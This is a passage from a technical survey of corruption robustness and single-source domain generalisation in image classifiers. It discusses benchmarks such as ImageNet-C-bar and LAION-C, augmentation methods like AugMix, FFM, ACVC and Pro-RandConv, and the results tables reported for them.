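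The main experiment uses 512 augmentation schemes, one for each subset of nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour. For each scheme, Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 40-2 and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the distance between the scheme and that corruption. The rank correlation is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. It reaches 0.90 for impulse noise, which, like solarisation, adds bright pixels, and 0.86 for motion blur. For brightness, JPEG compression and pixelation it is only 0.27 to 0.35.

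A correlation across schemes could have other causes, since schemes with more operations also give more variety. In a further experiment that controls for this better, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions, and trained on small fixed subsets. About 1,000 randomly chosen transformations were enough to match full AugMix. Training on about 100 of the nearest ones beat it by roughly one point, whereas training on the most distant ones lowered accuracy by about five points. All of these transformations came from the same basic operations, so much of AugMix's success on this benchmark seems to depend on the samples that happen to resemble the test corruptions.

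### Ten corruptions chosen to be different

Mintun and colleagues then built two new benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar. They started with 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and noise, at strengths that leave the picture recognisable to a person. From these they sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten. A set qualified only if the error rate of a network trained with default augmentation was within one percentage point of its error rate on the old benchmark. Without this condition, a search for distant corruptions might have found only the most destructive ones.

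Mintun and colleagues measured how far each new corruption lay from the nearest old one, averaged this over the set, and kept the ten corruptions that added most to the distance. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. ImageNet-C-bar has six patterns of noise or waves (blue, brown, plasma, Perlin, single-frequency and concentric sine waves), two kinds of sparkle, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, and the distortion caused by light passing through rippled water. The CIFAR version shares some of these and adds others, such as chromatic aberration and a pinch-and-twirl warp.

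The table gives error rates in per cent. Of the methods new here, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in other styles, ANT learns a damaging noise distribution, and DeepAugment distorts an image's representation inside a network.

| Training | Error, old benchmark | Error, C-bar | Gain over default, old (points) | Gain over default, C-bar (points) |
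|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, ResNet-50** | | | | |
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |
| **CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet 40-2** | | | | |
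| Default | 27.0 | 27.1 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Every augmentation method helps less on the new corruptions than on the old ones. AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix keeps 60% of its improvement on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. On CIFAR-10, AugMix removes 59% of the default network's errors on the old benchmark and 41% on the new one, which is still a large improvement.

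The remaining gains are uneven. DeepAugment with AugMix reduces the error on single-frequency noise from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 74.3%. The advantage of AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian over default training depends almost entirely on the inclusion of two of the ten corruptions, blue noise and the checkerboard. Without these corruptions, the two methods' average errors would be 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for default training.

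The losses in the table seem to come from the augmentations rather than from the new corruptions being harder for any robust model. Mintun and colleagues checked five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation and found no consistent loss. A small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) even improved, from 44.5% error to 41.1%. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues later tested 24 networks trained on ImageNet alone, from older ResNets to recent transformers. None loses more than 1.5 points of accuracy from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, and the largest MaxViT transformer gains almost seven.

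The distance measure is less reliable than the benchmark. It places blue noise far from every old corruption, although blue noise looks much like impulse noise and all the augmentation methods help with it. Stylized-ImageNet also loses two thirds of its gain, even though its painted images don't resemble any of the corruptions. The basic warning still applies, however, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant direction in corruption robustness research.

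### Spatial frequency

M-ADA and ME-ADA do not choose operations from a list, so their designers could not have included a test corruption by accident. They help most with noise and do worse than ordinary training on contrast. An earlier account of augmentation explains this pattern through spatial frequency.

An image is a sum of waves. The low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and the high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted clean images from their corrupted copies and measured the frequencies of the differences. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, so it has a larger share at high frequencies than a natural image does. Fog and reduced contrast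 mostly change the low frequencies.

Training on images with added Gaussian noise, or on adversarial examples, helps with noise and many kinds of blur but hurts on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%. To find out why, they added a single wave of fixed strength to each test image and repeated the test for every frequency. An ordinary network fails at all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of training make a network much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as the other two. Networks trained on noise or adversarial examples have apparently learned to ignore fine detail and rely on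 coarse structure, which fog and low contrast disturb.

This suggests training on low-frequency noise to prepare for fog. Yin and colleagues tried it, with noise that has the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but *less* robust to fog:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (accuracy, %) | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
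| Training on fog-like noise (accuracy, %) | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

A spectrum records how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up, and the network probably needs both. Frequency can explain why a method that helps with noise does harm elsewhere, but matching a corruption's frequencies does not guarantee robustness to it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *FFM*, apply the frequency account to single-source domain generalisation. They plot the average changes that two earlier methods make to the CIFAR-10 training images. The 2018 worst-case search mostly changes high frequencies, while their own Learning to Diversify mostly changes low ones. FFM (factorized frequency modification) does both. One branch perturbs the spectrum to produce noise, and another changes the strength of the waves, or amplitude, but not their positions, or phase. If $F(x)$ is the spectrum of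 an image and $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the outputs of the two branches, the spectrum of the new image is

$$F(\hat x)=F_1\circ M_1+F_2\circ M_2+F(x)\circ(1-M),$$

where the masks $M_1$ and $M_2$ select the frequencies that each branch may change, $M$ covers everything that either mask selects, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. FFM learns the masks along with the branches. The branches try to push images of the same class apart in the classifier's features, and the classifier tries to pull them back together.

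The next table averages the published CIFAR-10-C accuracies at severity 5 within each corruption family. All rows use a Wide ResNet 16-4.

| Training | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital | All 15 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.3 | 56.7 | 30.0 | 62.3 | 55.4 |
| M-ADA | 75.5 | 63.8 | 54.2 | 65.1 | 64.7 |
| ME-ADA | 74.6 | 71.6 | 55.1 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Learning to Diversify | 76.4 | 66.9 | 55.6 | 70.3 | 67.7 |
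| FFM | 83.2 | 78.0 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 76.5 |

(The paper gives FFM an average of 77.8%, which seems to include the four extra corruption types.)

FFM is best in every family. Its most striking result is 78.5% on contrast, more than twice ERM's accuracy. This fits the frequency account, but it also fits the findings of Mintun and colleagues. Lowering an image's contrast shrinks the amplitude of its waves without changing their phases, and the amplitude branch can make almost exactly that change. FFM may well have produced low-contrast images during training, even though it was never given a contrast operation.

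The results on impulse noise are harder to explain with either account. FFM scores 80.9% on Gaussian noise and 82.7% on shot noise but only 23.2% on impulse noise, slightly worse than ERM, although all three disturb fine detail. Learning to Diversify does even worse on impulse noise in the same table, at 13.6%. Its average over the three noise types was 73.3% in the group's 2021 paper but is 55.6% here, so something in the new training or test set-up may be responsible for the low impulse noise scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues report results without each branch only for PACS, where removing the amplitude branch lowers accuracy by 3.3 points and removing the noise branch lowers it by 1.7. The claim that each branch protects against its own range of frequencies therefore remains plausible but untested on corrupted images.

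### Corruptions in web-scale training data

Many vision models are now pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. A well-known example is CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Nobody has looked through these images one by one, so overlap with the test corruptions is harder to check than it is for augmentations, whose code anyone can inspect. Web images include blurred snapshots, grainy night scenes and files compressed many times. The source domain for such a model is therefore a mixture of many kinds of image, not just clean photographs, and some of them probably look like the test corruptions.

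In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) give three pieces of evidence for this. First, they searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found images with similar corruptions. Second, they measured how far ImageNet-C and their own new benchmark are from LAION, using FID, a standard distance score, on CLIP features. The distance is about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new benchmark. Third, models that do well on ImageNet-C do much worse on the new benchmark.

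The search is convincing within its limits, but it doesn't establish how many corrupted images there are. The argument from difficulty is weaker. A test can be hard because its images are unfamiliar or because they contain little information, and Li and colleagues adjusted the new distortions until, at the strongest level, either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess.

### Distortions too strange for the web

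LAION-C has six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. Li and colleagues applied them to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 images. They tested 58 vision models and also asked 19 people to classify distorted images in a darkened laboratory. People saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had two more seconds to choose a class. Guessing at random would give 6.25% accuracy.

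The table lists accuracy in per cent for the best model (EVA-G, a very large vision transformer), GPT-4o, and the most accurate person. The last two columns show the accuracy of ViT-H, a large transformer trained on LAION images, before and after further training on the distortions.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Best person | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of other pictures | 48.8 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
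| Short vertical strokes | 53.6 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Shifted blocks and colours ("glitched") | 70.8 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 97.2 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Patches of other photographs ("stickers") | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Average | 67.5 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 87.7 |

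The average person scored 47.0%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%, are 2024 models that their makers have since replaced. (For shapes and stickers, ViT-H's starting accuracies disagree with a breakdown by strength elsewhere in the paper, so those two figures are uncertain.)

The fine-tuning experiment shows how much of the error could come from lost information, which the accuracy figures for CIFAR-10-C did not. One network can reach 87.7% accuracy on average, so at most 12.3 points of error are unavoidable. EVA-G's error is 32.5 points, so at least 20 of them are failures to generalise.

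Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions. The average supports this, but the models' lead comes from three of the six distortions. On mosaics and glitched images, the best person outperforms every model in the paper's main results. The stickers cover 66% to 92% of the object, depending on the strength, and Li and colleagues suspect that models infer the class from the background that remains visible, which is useful but not quite object recognition. The models' mistakes also agree only weakly with people's.

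The results suggest that prior exposure doesn't fully explain why web-trained models cope with corruption. If it did, these models should score close to chance on LAION-C, but EVA-G scores far above that. Across 40 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C accuracy is 0.66, so about 83% of model pairs rank in the same order on both. ImageNet-C accuracy is therefore still informative about robustness to unfamiliar distortions, even for models that have probably seen ImageNet-C's corruptions in training.

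### Counting and removing target-like images

A better test is to remove the target-like images and train again. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) did this for changes of style in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random images from a LAION collection of about 200 million as natural, as renditions (sketches, paintings and similar pictures) or as ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. Using thresholds that gave 98% precision on held-out images, they found that at least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, are renditions. At least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set is also renditions, so even this traditional source domain does not consist entirely of natural images.

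Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million images that their classifier marked as natural. This model did noticeably worse on sketches and other renditions than CLIP models trained on unfiltered web data. They conclude that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalisation to new styles.

This seems to contradict *Feature contamination* (2024), which cites experiments in which CLIP kept much of its robustness after researchers removed training images similar to the test sets. But those experiments removed only near-copies of particular test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifier on one of the reduced collections and found that at least 6.4% of it was still renditions. Removing a copy of one test sketch leaves millions of other sketches in place, but for domain generalisation the whole domain should be absent.

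For corruptions, the corresponding experiment would remove every blurred, noisy or heavily compressed image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' natural collection doesn't do this, because they sorted images by style and accepted photographs with minor filters. A corruption filter would also need an arbitrary threshold, since almost every web image has some noise and compression. The evidence that exposure inflates results is therefore strong for sketches, but for blur and noise it is limited to examples and feature distances.

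The ImageNet-C-bar results in the survey by Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether web-trained models are robust mainly because they were exposed to ordinary blur and noise. If so, they should be less accurate on plasma noise and rippled-water distortions, which are presumably rarer online. Of the survey's ten vision transformers pre-trained on web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, eight are more accurate on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two are at most 0.3 points less accurate. This is only a weak test, because some transformers that were not trained on web images show the same pattern, but there is no sign of the loss seen with Patch Gaussian.

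### Model size and data size

If exposure were decisive, more web data should reliably bring more robustness. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues conclude that corruption robustness does not necessarily grow with either the amount of data or the size of the model. Their results on ImageNet-C support the claim about data quite well. These are mCE values, where lower is better:

| Pretraining images | ViT-B (87 million parameters) | ViT-L (304 million) | ViT-H (632 million) |
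|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 61.8 | 39.7 | – |
| WIT-400M (web) | 50.7 | 38.7 | – |
| LAION-2B (web) | 50.3 | 48.3 | 39.8 |
| WIT-400M, then ImageNet-12k | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |
| LAION-2B, then ImageNet-12k | 46.0 | 40.0 | 35.8 |

ViT-L scores much better when pretrained on the 400 million images of WIT-400M than on the two billion of LAION-2B. The best model in the survey is a BEiT v2 transformer with an mCE of 28.6, and its listed pretraining data is the far smaller ImageNet-21k. It was trained differently from the models above, and the training method evidently matters at least as much as the number of images.

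Larger models can be more robust, but not reliably. In both LAION-2B rows of the table, going from ViT-B to ViT-H lowers the mCE by more than a fifth, and the larger BEiT v2 has an mCE about nine points below that of the smaller one. Two sizes of ConvNeXt, however, differ by only 0.1. The survey calls the gains from large models negligible relative to the resources they require, which fits the networks trained on ImageNet alone, where the gains become very small above about 100 million parameters.

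Newer measurements on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, mostly agree. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 corruption settings, and concludes that robustness is "not a function of parameter count". All four families are open-weight, so this is weak evidence about the largest closed systems. Training on web data doesn't ensure robustness either. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares CLIP with two similar models, SigLIP and ALIGN, in six application areas. ALIGN is the most accurate on clean images, but its accuracy drops even under moderate noise, while CLIP has the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) in all six areas.

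Corruption can also change a model's answers without lowering its accuracy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions under 19 corruption types and found that mild corruption sometimes raises accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a slight blur corrects eight wrong answers but makes five right answers wrong. Its accuracy rises to 63%, although the blur has changed at least 13 answers. Sui and colleagues therefore also track how the model's probabilities shift among the possible answers. They chose questions on which corruption affects the prediction, so their figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

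### Wanting robustness and testing generalisation

Someone deploying a classifier may object that it doesn't matter whether the test corruptions are unseen. If a model copes with blur because it has seen a million blurred photographs, the user has no reason to care how it learned to.

This correctly describes what practitioners want, and the evidence on augmentation supports acting on it. Mintun and colleagues find that adding many irrelevant transformations to training raises the error much less than adding a few relevant ones lowers it. A broad mixture is therefore a low-risk precaution, and an engineer who expects fog should train on fog. Some later methods train on the benchmark corruptions themselves.

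If an engineer trains a model on fog, a good score on fog is evidence of robustness to fog, but only weak evidence of robustness to glare or to a fault in next year's camera. Those are the cases for which someone would turn to domain generalisation. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating robustness as a second learning problem, in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruptions are the test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten basic operations in several of the augmentation schemes and 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so overfitting is easy and some dissimilar corruptions should be held back for a final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose.

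Single-source theory also does not fit web-trained models. Their training data mixes many kinds of image, so the setting is closer to multi-source domain generalisation, where the bound of Blanchard and colleagues favours many domains over many examples from one. Robustness from this variety can be real generalisation, as the LAION-C results suggest, but it is not generalisation from one clean domain.

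Li and colleagues think LAION probably contains all realistic corruptions, so they tested models trained on it with mosaics and stickers, which no camera produces by accident. But the more certain a researcher wants to be that a distortion is absent from the web, the less it will resemble anything a deployed model is likely to face.

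## Corruptions used for training, changes of style used for testing: ACVC, 2022

Researchers can train on the benchmark corruptions if they test on something else. In *Attention Consistency on Visual Corruptions for Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Cugu, Mancini and colleagues (2022) train on corrupted photographs and test on paintings, cartoons, sketches and clip art. If corruptions and changes of style pose the same problem for a network, training on one should help with the other.

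Their method, ACVC, takes each clean training image $X$, draws one of 22 corruptions at random and applies it at one of five severities. Nineteen of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C, including the four extras. The other three change the image's Fourier transform:

- Phase scaling multiplies the phases of the waves by a number from 0.5 to 0.9, which adds artefacts that hide parts of the scene.
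- Constant amplitude gives every wave the same strength. Objects stay recognisable but lose most of their colour and texture. (The inverse transform is linear, so the five severities of this corruption differ only in overall intensity.)
- A high-pass filter removes the lowest frequencies and leaves mostly edges.

The network learns to classify both the clean image and the corrupted copy $\hat X$. An additional loss trains it to rely on the same part of both images.

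### Class activation maps and the attention loss

A class activation map shows how much each part of an image contributes to the score for a class. The last feature layer of a network such as ResNet-18 is a grid of locations, each with a list of features $g_i(X)$. The network averages these lists over the grid and multiplies the average by a weight vector $w_c$ to get the score for class $c$. Multiplying first and averaging afterwards gives the same score, so $w_c^\top g_i(X)$ measures the contribution of location $i$. Cugu and colleagues convert these contributions into proportions that add up to 1:

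$$M_c(i)=\frac{\exp\big(w_c^\top g_i(X)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(w_c^\top g_j(X)/T\big)} .$$

A low temperature $T$ concentrates the map on its peaks. "Attention" in the method's name refers to this map, not to a transformer's attention layers.

If $f^y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$, and $\hat M$ is the map for the corrupted copy, the full loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\ln f^y(X)-\ln f^y(\hat X)+\lambda\Big[\mathrm{JS}(M_y;\hat M_y)+\sum_{c\in C_k}\big(\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,M_c)+\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\hat M_c)\big)\Big].$$

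The Jensen–Shannon term is the attention loss itself and compares the two maps for the correct class. The sum runs over the three wrong classes with the highest predicted probability and pushes their maps towards the uniform distribution $U$, because networks often produce sharply localised maps even for objects that are not in the picture. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.06.

AugMix also uses a Jensen–Shannon term, but applies it to the predicted class probabilities. Suppose the grid has four locations and the map for "dog" is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) on the corrupted one. The contributions have only swapped locations, so their average can be the same in both images, which would make the score for "dog" the same too. If the other scores also match, AugMix's term is zero. The attention loss is 0.25, out of a possible 0.69, because the largest contribution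 is in a different location.

### Results on paintings, drawings and clip art

Cugu and colleagues run three experiments with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, each with photographs as the only source domain. The first trains on 1,499 photographs in seven classes from PACS. The second trains on 7,783 photographs in ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and tests on the six domains of DomainNet. The third trains on DomainNet's photographs, in 345 classes, and tests on its other five domains. These include Infograph, where charts and text surround the object, and Quickdraw, which contains crude line drawings.

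The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Corruptions only" is ACVC without the two map terms. RandAugment applies operations drawn at random from a fixed list that omits most corruptions.

| Source and target | ERM | ME-ADA | AugMix | RandAugment | Corruptions only | ACVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PACS photographs** | | | | | | |
| Art | 55.6 | 55.6 | 63.9 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| Cartoon | 18.6 | 28.9 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
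| Sketch | 25.8 | 24.6 | 30.9 | 37.0 | 43.8 | 46.4 |
| Average | 33.3 | 36.4 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 47.1 | 48.2 |
| **COCO** | | | | | | |
| Real photographs | 84.2 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.3 |
| Painting | 78.6 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 82.4 |
| Infograph | 31.6 | 28.6 | 33.5 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| Clipart | 62.9 | 63.9 | 71.4 | 68.0 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Sketch | 44.9 | 45.3 | 52.0 | 52.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
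| Quickdraw | 12.6 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 |
| Average | 52.4 | 51.7 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| **DomainNet photographs** | | | | | | |
| Painting | 38.1 | 38.0 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| Infograph | 13.3 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 12.9 |
| Clipart | 37.9 | 40.3 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Sketch | 26.3 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 30.6 | 30.9 |
| Quickdraw | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
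| Average | 23.8 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 26.9 |

Training on corrupted photographs helps with artwork the network has never seen. ACVC has the highest average in all three experiments, with gains over ERM of 14.9, 7.6 and 3.1 points. The gains are largest on sketches, at 20.6 points on PACS and 17.8 when training on COCO.

The lead over ordinary augmentation is much narrower. When the source is COCO, training on corruptions alone beats AugMix by 1.8 points on average, but nearly all of this comes from sketches. Over the other five targets, corruptions average 57.9% and AugMix 57.7%. On PACS, corruptions are no better than RandAugment for paintings and slightly better for cartoons. In the DomainNet experiment, training on corruptions beats AugMix by 0.2 points, and ACVC has the lowest accuracy of all the methods on Infograph.

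### Corruptions and attention in the ablation

Cugu and colleagues also trained on parts of the corruption set, without the attention loss (average accuracy in per cent):

| Training corruptions | PACS | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 52.4 |
| Noise | 35.5 | 53.2 |
| Blur | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| Digital | 39.8 | 55.1 |
| Weather | 40.4 | 55.7 |
| Fourier | 34.2 | 54.2 |
| All 19 from ImageNet-C | 42.1 | 55.5 |
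| All 22 | 47.1 | 58.6 |

Training with the nineteen ImageNet-C corruptions alone gives lower accuracy than RandAugment on both benchmarks, and lower accuracy than AugMix on COCO. The corruptions help with changes of style, but there is no sign that they help more than rotations and colour changes. Noise contributes least of the four ImageNet-C families, although M-ADA and ME-ADA made some of their largest gains on images corrupted with noise. Robustness to noise seems to help little with paintings and drawings.

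The method's lead therefore depends on the three Fourier changes, which add 5.0 points on PACS and 3.1 on COCO. Part of this gain may arise because pictures reduced to edges or stripped of colour and texture look rather like drawings, which would also fit the large lead on sketches. Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Fourier changes alone gain less than a point on PACS. Cugu and colleagues conclude that a random mixture of many corruptions is the best choice when nothing is known about the target.

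The attention loss contributes much less than the corruptions. Adding both map terms raises average accuracy by 1.1 points on PACS, 1.4 on COCO and 0.2 on DomainNet. The PACS gain is smaller than the spread between runs, which is 1.7 points without the map terms and 2.8 with them, so only the COCO gain is reasonably secure. On COCO, either term alone achieves about 59.7%. Replacing the terms with AugMix's loss, which encourages predictions to agree, lowers accuracy from 58.6% to 57.8%, which supports comparing maps instead. Cugu and colleagues also tried using COCO's object outlines as a fixed target for the maps. This reached only 58.7%, perhaps because it forces the map to cover the whole object, when a few distinctive parts would be enough to recognise it.

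ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C can no longer test a network trained this way on unseen corruptions, because it has trained on every type at every severity. Mintun and colleagues found overlap between some augmentations and test corruptions, and here that overlap is complete and deliberate. A fairer test would need different corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C-bar. Cugu and colleagues report no corruption scores, so their experiments measure transfer from corruptions to styles but not robustness to new corruptions.

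They also warn that the method may not suit sources that contain little information. Corrupting a photograph removes some of its abundant detail, but corrupting a sketch may remove the few lines that identify the object.

### Random convolutions

Blurring an image is a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Random convolution, or RandConv, instead draws the weights at random for each batch of training images. This changes colours and textures while mostly preserving shapes. However, a large random filter can destroy the object along with the texture.

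*Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (Choi, Das and colleagues, 2023) introduced Pro-RandConv, which draws one filter of 3 by 3 pixels and applies it between one and ten times. Repetition widens the area that influences each pixel but keeps most of the weight near the centre. In one dimension, for example, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours twice gives five pixels weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Pro-RandConv also shifts the positions that the filter reads from and randomly changes the contrast after each step.

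This table gives accuracy on PACS for a ResNet-18, averaged over the three domains not used for training:

| Source domain | ERM | RandConv | Pro-RandConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 74.6 | 76.9 | 77.0 |
| Cartoon | 73.4 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Photographs | 56.3 | 62.5 | 62.9 |
| Sketch | 48.3 | 54.1 | 57.1 |
| Average | 63.2 | 67.5 | 68.9 |

Distorting texture helps whichever domain is used for training, including sketches. Most of the gain comes from the single random filter. The progressive version adds more on digits, where it averages 81.4%, against 74.8% for RandConv and 52.0% for ERM. Repeating the same filter matters, since applying a new random filter at each step gives only 66.5% on PACS and 74.7% on digits, no better than RandConv. On VLCS, whose domains are all collections of photographs, Pro-RandConv improves on RandConv by only 0.3 points with a ResNet-18, but by 3.9 with the older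 AlexNet.

Choi and colleagues' ERM network, trained on photographs, reaches 56.3% on the other three PACS domains. Cugu and colleagues report 33.3% for the same architecture, source and targets. This 23-point difference is larger than any method's gain on PACS in either paper. The training recipes differ in length, batch size and learning rate, and Cugu and colleagues use no augmentation for their baseline. These scores therefore don't justify ranking Pro-RandConv (62.9%) above ACVC (48.2%). ACVC's gain of 14.9 points might also shrink with a stronger baseline.

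### Do gains on corruptions carry over?

ACVC and Pro-RandConv change the training and measure how well the model then handles changes of style. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) instead compares 204 already trained ImageNet models to see whether those that handle corruptions well also handle other shifts well.

Better classifiers tend to do better on every test set, so Taori and colleagues subtract the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one, using only models without special robustness training. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it exceeds the prediction:

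$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually reach 69% on the shifted set, and those with 82% usually reach 71%. A model that reaches 71% on the shifted set has an effective robustness of two percentage points if its standard accuracy is 80%, but zero if its standard accuracy is 82%, because ordinary models with that standard accuracy usually do as well.

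Taori and colleagues used ImageNetV2 as the natural shift, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor, but training on those corruptions did not produce substantial robustness to the new photographs. Only larger and more varied training data helped across several natural shifts, and it helped inconsistently.

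In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues dispute the conclusion that robustness to synthetic changes does not transfer. They collected ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The table shows ResNet-50 error rates in per cent. The last column repeats the ImageNet-C errors that Mintun and colleagues measured for the same training methods.

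| Training | Clean, 200 classes | Renditions | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.9 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | – |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | – |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 52.4 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 49.2 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 46.6 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 41.0 |

The combination in the last row removes 29% of the default network's errors on ImageNet-C and 17% on renditions. A substantial part of the gain therefore carries over, even though standard accuracy barely changes. As in the ACVC ablation, noise transfers poorly. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurred photographs and found that every intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these.

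Augmentation did not reliably help with other shifts. A shopfront classifier trained on street images from North America had an error rate of 27.2% on images from that region and 56.7% on images from France. AugMix reduced the error in France to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. When the size, angle and visibility of clothes changed, augmentation also helped little beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy.

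The disagreement between the two papers is more about terminology than measurements. Taori and colleagues themselves find an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R for DeepAugment with AugMix. Renditions change texture and local detail, as many corruptions do. A French shopfront or a newly collected photograph differs in what it shows, and training on blur and compression doesn't teach a network about French architecture. "Natural shift" covers both cases, so a single correlation for all natural shifts would mean little.

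The choice of corruptions matters too. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, a 2021 paper, selects sets of corruptions that avoid near-duplicates. Robustness to these sets correlates much better with robustness to renditions and sketches than robustness to ImageNet-C does. The weak correlation that Taori and colleagues found therefore comes partly from averaging over ImageNet-C's corruptions.

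### Evidence since 2024

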